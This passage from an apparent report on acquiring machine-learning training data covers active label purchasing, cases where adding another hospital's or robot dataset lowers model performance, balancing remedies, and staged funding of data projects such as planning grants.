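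Fixed costs complicate all these plans. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, counts set-up, calibration, resets and rejected recordings among the costs of robot data. It also notes that repeating demonstrations in one setting brings diminishing returns. Changing the room for every demonstration might therefore look like the best plan when judged per demonstration but the worst when judged per hour. To account for this, *Scale Up Strategically* (2026) sets one budget for demonstrations and another for changes to the scene or task, where replacing a red cube with a blue one counts as one change. It then favours the factors that robots tend to learn least well, such as an object's size.

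### Buying one label at a time

A buyer who already has the inputs and lacks only the labels can decide on each label separately. For example, an estate agent may know the size and location of every house in a district but not what each one sold for. Huang and Pinson (2025), in *How to Purchase Labels?*, design a market in which such a buyer acquires labels one at a time from their owners. The market uses active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which example to label next.

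For a linear model, one measure of that uncertainty is

xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where X holds the inputs that already have labels and x is a candidate. With a single input, this is x² divided by the sum of the squares so far. If the buyer has labels for inputs of 1, 1 and 2, a candidate of 1 scores 1/6 and a candidate of 3 scores 9/6, so the buyer would choose the 3. Huang and Pinson's other method fits several models to resampled data and buys the label on which their predictions disagree most.

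The buyer learns the actual gain only after obtaining the label, so someone has to bear the risk that the label is useless. One pricing rule has the buyer pay the seller's asking price regardless of the result, while the other has the buyer pay a fixed amount per unit of improvement and nothing if the label does not help. The second rule brings back Arrow's problem, because the buyer sees the label before paying and has a reason to say it did not help.

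On data about house sales in Taiwan, the two active methods needed 10 or 11 labels to reduce the variance of the model's estimates by 20%. Random buying needed 20 labels, and buying the cheapest labels first needed 30. At the sellers' asking prices, the active methods cost about £4 to £5 and random buying cost about £10.

The result did not hold for forecasting a building's energy use. Under every method, the £1,200 budget paid for 40 labels at £30 each. Random buying reduced the squared error by 12.70%, while the active methods reduced it by 11.12% and 11.39%. The results probably differ because the two tests measured different things. In a linear model, the variance of the estimates depends mainly on which inputs have labels, and the active methods choose inputs roughly to reduce that variance. Forecasting error also depends on whether the model fits the building, and data from an unusual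 hour in another building may not help with that.

With factored scaling curves, by contrast, the developer commits to a batch before anyone records it, based on a forecast for the whole factor. Buying labels one at a time doesn't require a long-range forecast, but it does require inputs that already exist and a model that takes little compute to retrain. The hospital team could use this method to choose which of its own unlabelled scans to send to radiologists, but not to decide whether to commission scans from a new machine.

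### When an added source does harm

All these methods can recommend a purchase that lowers the score, because their curves only rise as data is added. In Zha and colleagues' simulations, success on one task fell from 62.7% to 56.6% when the number of extra demonstrations, split equally among the factors, went from 20 to 100. In *Mulligan* (2026), also on robots, adding recordings of the robot's own successful attempts to human demonstrations lowered average success by 3.4 points (95% interval 0.2 to 6.5). In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), new demonstrations improved results in the conditions they covered and worsened them in a few others.

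In 37 of the 47 settings where adding a second hospital's chest X-rays did harm, Compton and colleagues found that accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis matched the usual pattern at their hospital and fell for the others. This would be expected if the model was using the hospital to predict the diagnosis. An image's source is easy to detect, as a network could usually identify which of the four datasets it came from using a patch of only 8 × 8 pixels.

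For most diseases, the damage tended to be greater when the disease was rarer in the added dataset than in the original one. A buyer can therefore ask a seller how common each diagnosis is, without seeing any images, and be wary of an archive with much lower rates than the buyer's existing data.

One remedy is balancing, which means discarding healthy cases from the dataset with the lower disease rate until the rates match. This can remove most of a dataset. Raising the pneumonia rate from 1.31% to 6.82% in a collection of 113,000 X-rays would mean discarding about 91,000 of them. Balancing improved the result in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had hurt, but the combined data then beat the original hospital's data alone in only 33 of those. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital's data had helped, probably because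 it removed useful data. The hospital team should therefore train three models, on its own scans, on the pooled scans and on the balanced pool, and keep the one that does best on its validation set.

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, looked for a way to choose among sources before pooling them. They used records from 12 intensive-care units to predict deaths, and scored each pair of hospitals by how easily a simple classifier could tell their patients apart, the score that SecureKL later computed under encryption. For one hospital, they compared several ways of enlarging the training set:

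| Training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| The hospital's own patients | 0.842 |
| With the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| With a mixture of all the others | 0.842 |
| With the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

These results came from logistic regression. A neural network tested on another hospital improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals, so data that harms one kind of model does not necessarily harm another.

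A more direct check is to train a model on the candidate hospital's data alone and test it on the buyer's patients. Across all pairs, the result had a correlation of 0.47 with the change from adding that hospital's data. The seller could run this test without releasing any records if the buyer supplied a validation set. Differences in age, sex and race between hospitals are the easiest to look up, but they had no significant relation to how well a model transferred.

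A model can improve overall while becoming less accurate for some groups. At the hospital where AUC rose to 0.855, accuracy for the worst-served group of patients fell from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues attribute this to small samples, and at another hospital the same strategy raised the figure from 58% to 83%. A buyer who cares about particular groups needs enough validation cases from each to judge whether such changes are due to chance.

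### Paying in stages

Since data from a source may help less than expected or do harm, a buyer has good reason to order a small batch first and buy the rest only if the results are good enough. Funders of scientific data can do the same on a larger scale. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Science Datasets*, a call for proposals issued with the UK government, asks applicants to name the technical milestones a project should meet before anyone spends heavily on enlarging the dataset, and the "proof of concept" results that would justify the increase.

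The competition has two stages. In the first, up to 25 four-page proposals, due in January 2026, could win a small prize (the call lists both £500 and £250), followed by help with finding partners and developing a fuller plan. In the second, up to ten of those winners could receive £5,000. The prizes cover planning but not data, so any pilot would need other funding.

The US National Science Foundation offers larger planning grants of up to $200,000, and awards of $2 million to $5 million, in a programme of up to $100 million. The programme mainly supports making existing datasets more useful, and collecting new data is a lower priority. A $200,000 planning grant would pay for itself if it had more than a one-in-ten chance of preventing a wasted $2 million award, or more than a one-in-25 chance for a $5 million award. Like any pilot test, it has value only if a bad result would stop the larger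 payment. A milestone would not save any money if applicants wrote it after seeing their pilot results, or if any plausible result would meet it.

Neither announcement mentions comparing applicants' forecasts with what the finished datasets achieved. Renaissance Philanthropy does ask how researchers will evaluate models trained on the data, and that evaluation would supply the actual results. For the comparison, applicants would also need to state the scores they expect on a named test, both at the pilot's size and at full size. The funder could then check the pilot forecast when the pilot ended, before releasing the rest of the money, and would learn over several rounds of grants how much to discount the full-size forecasts.
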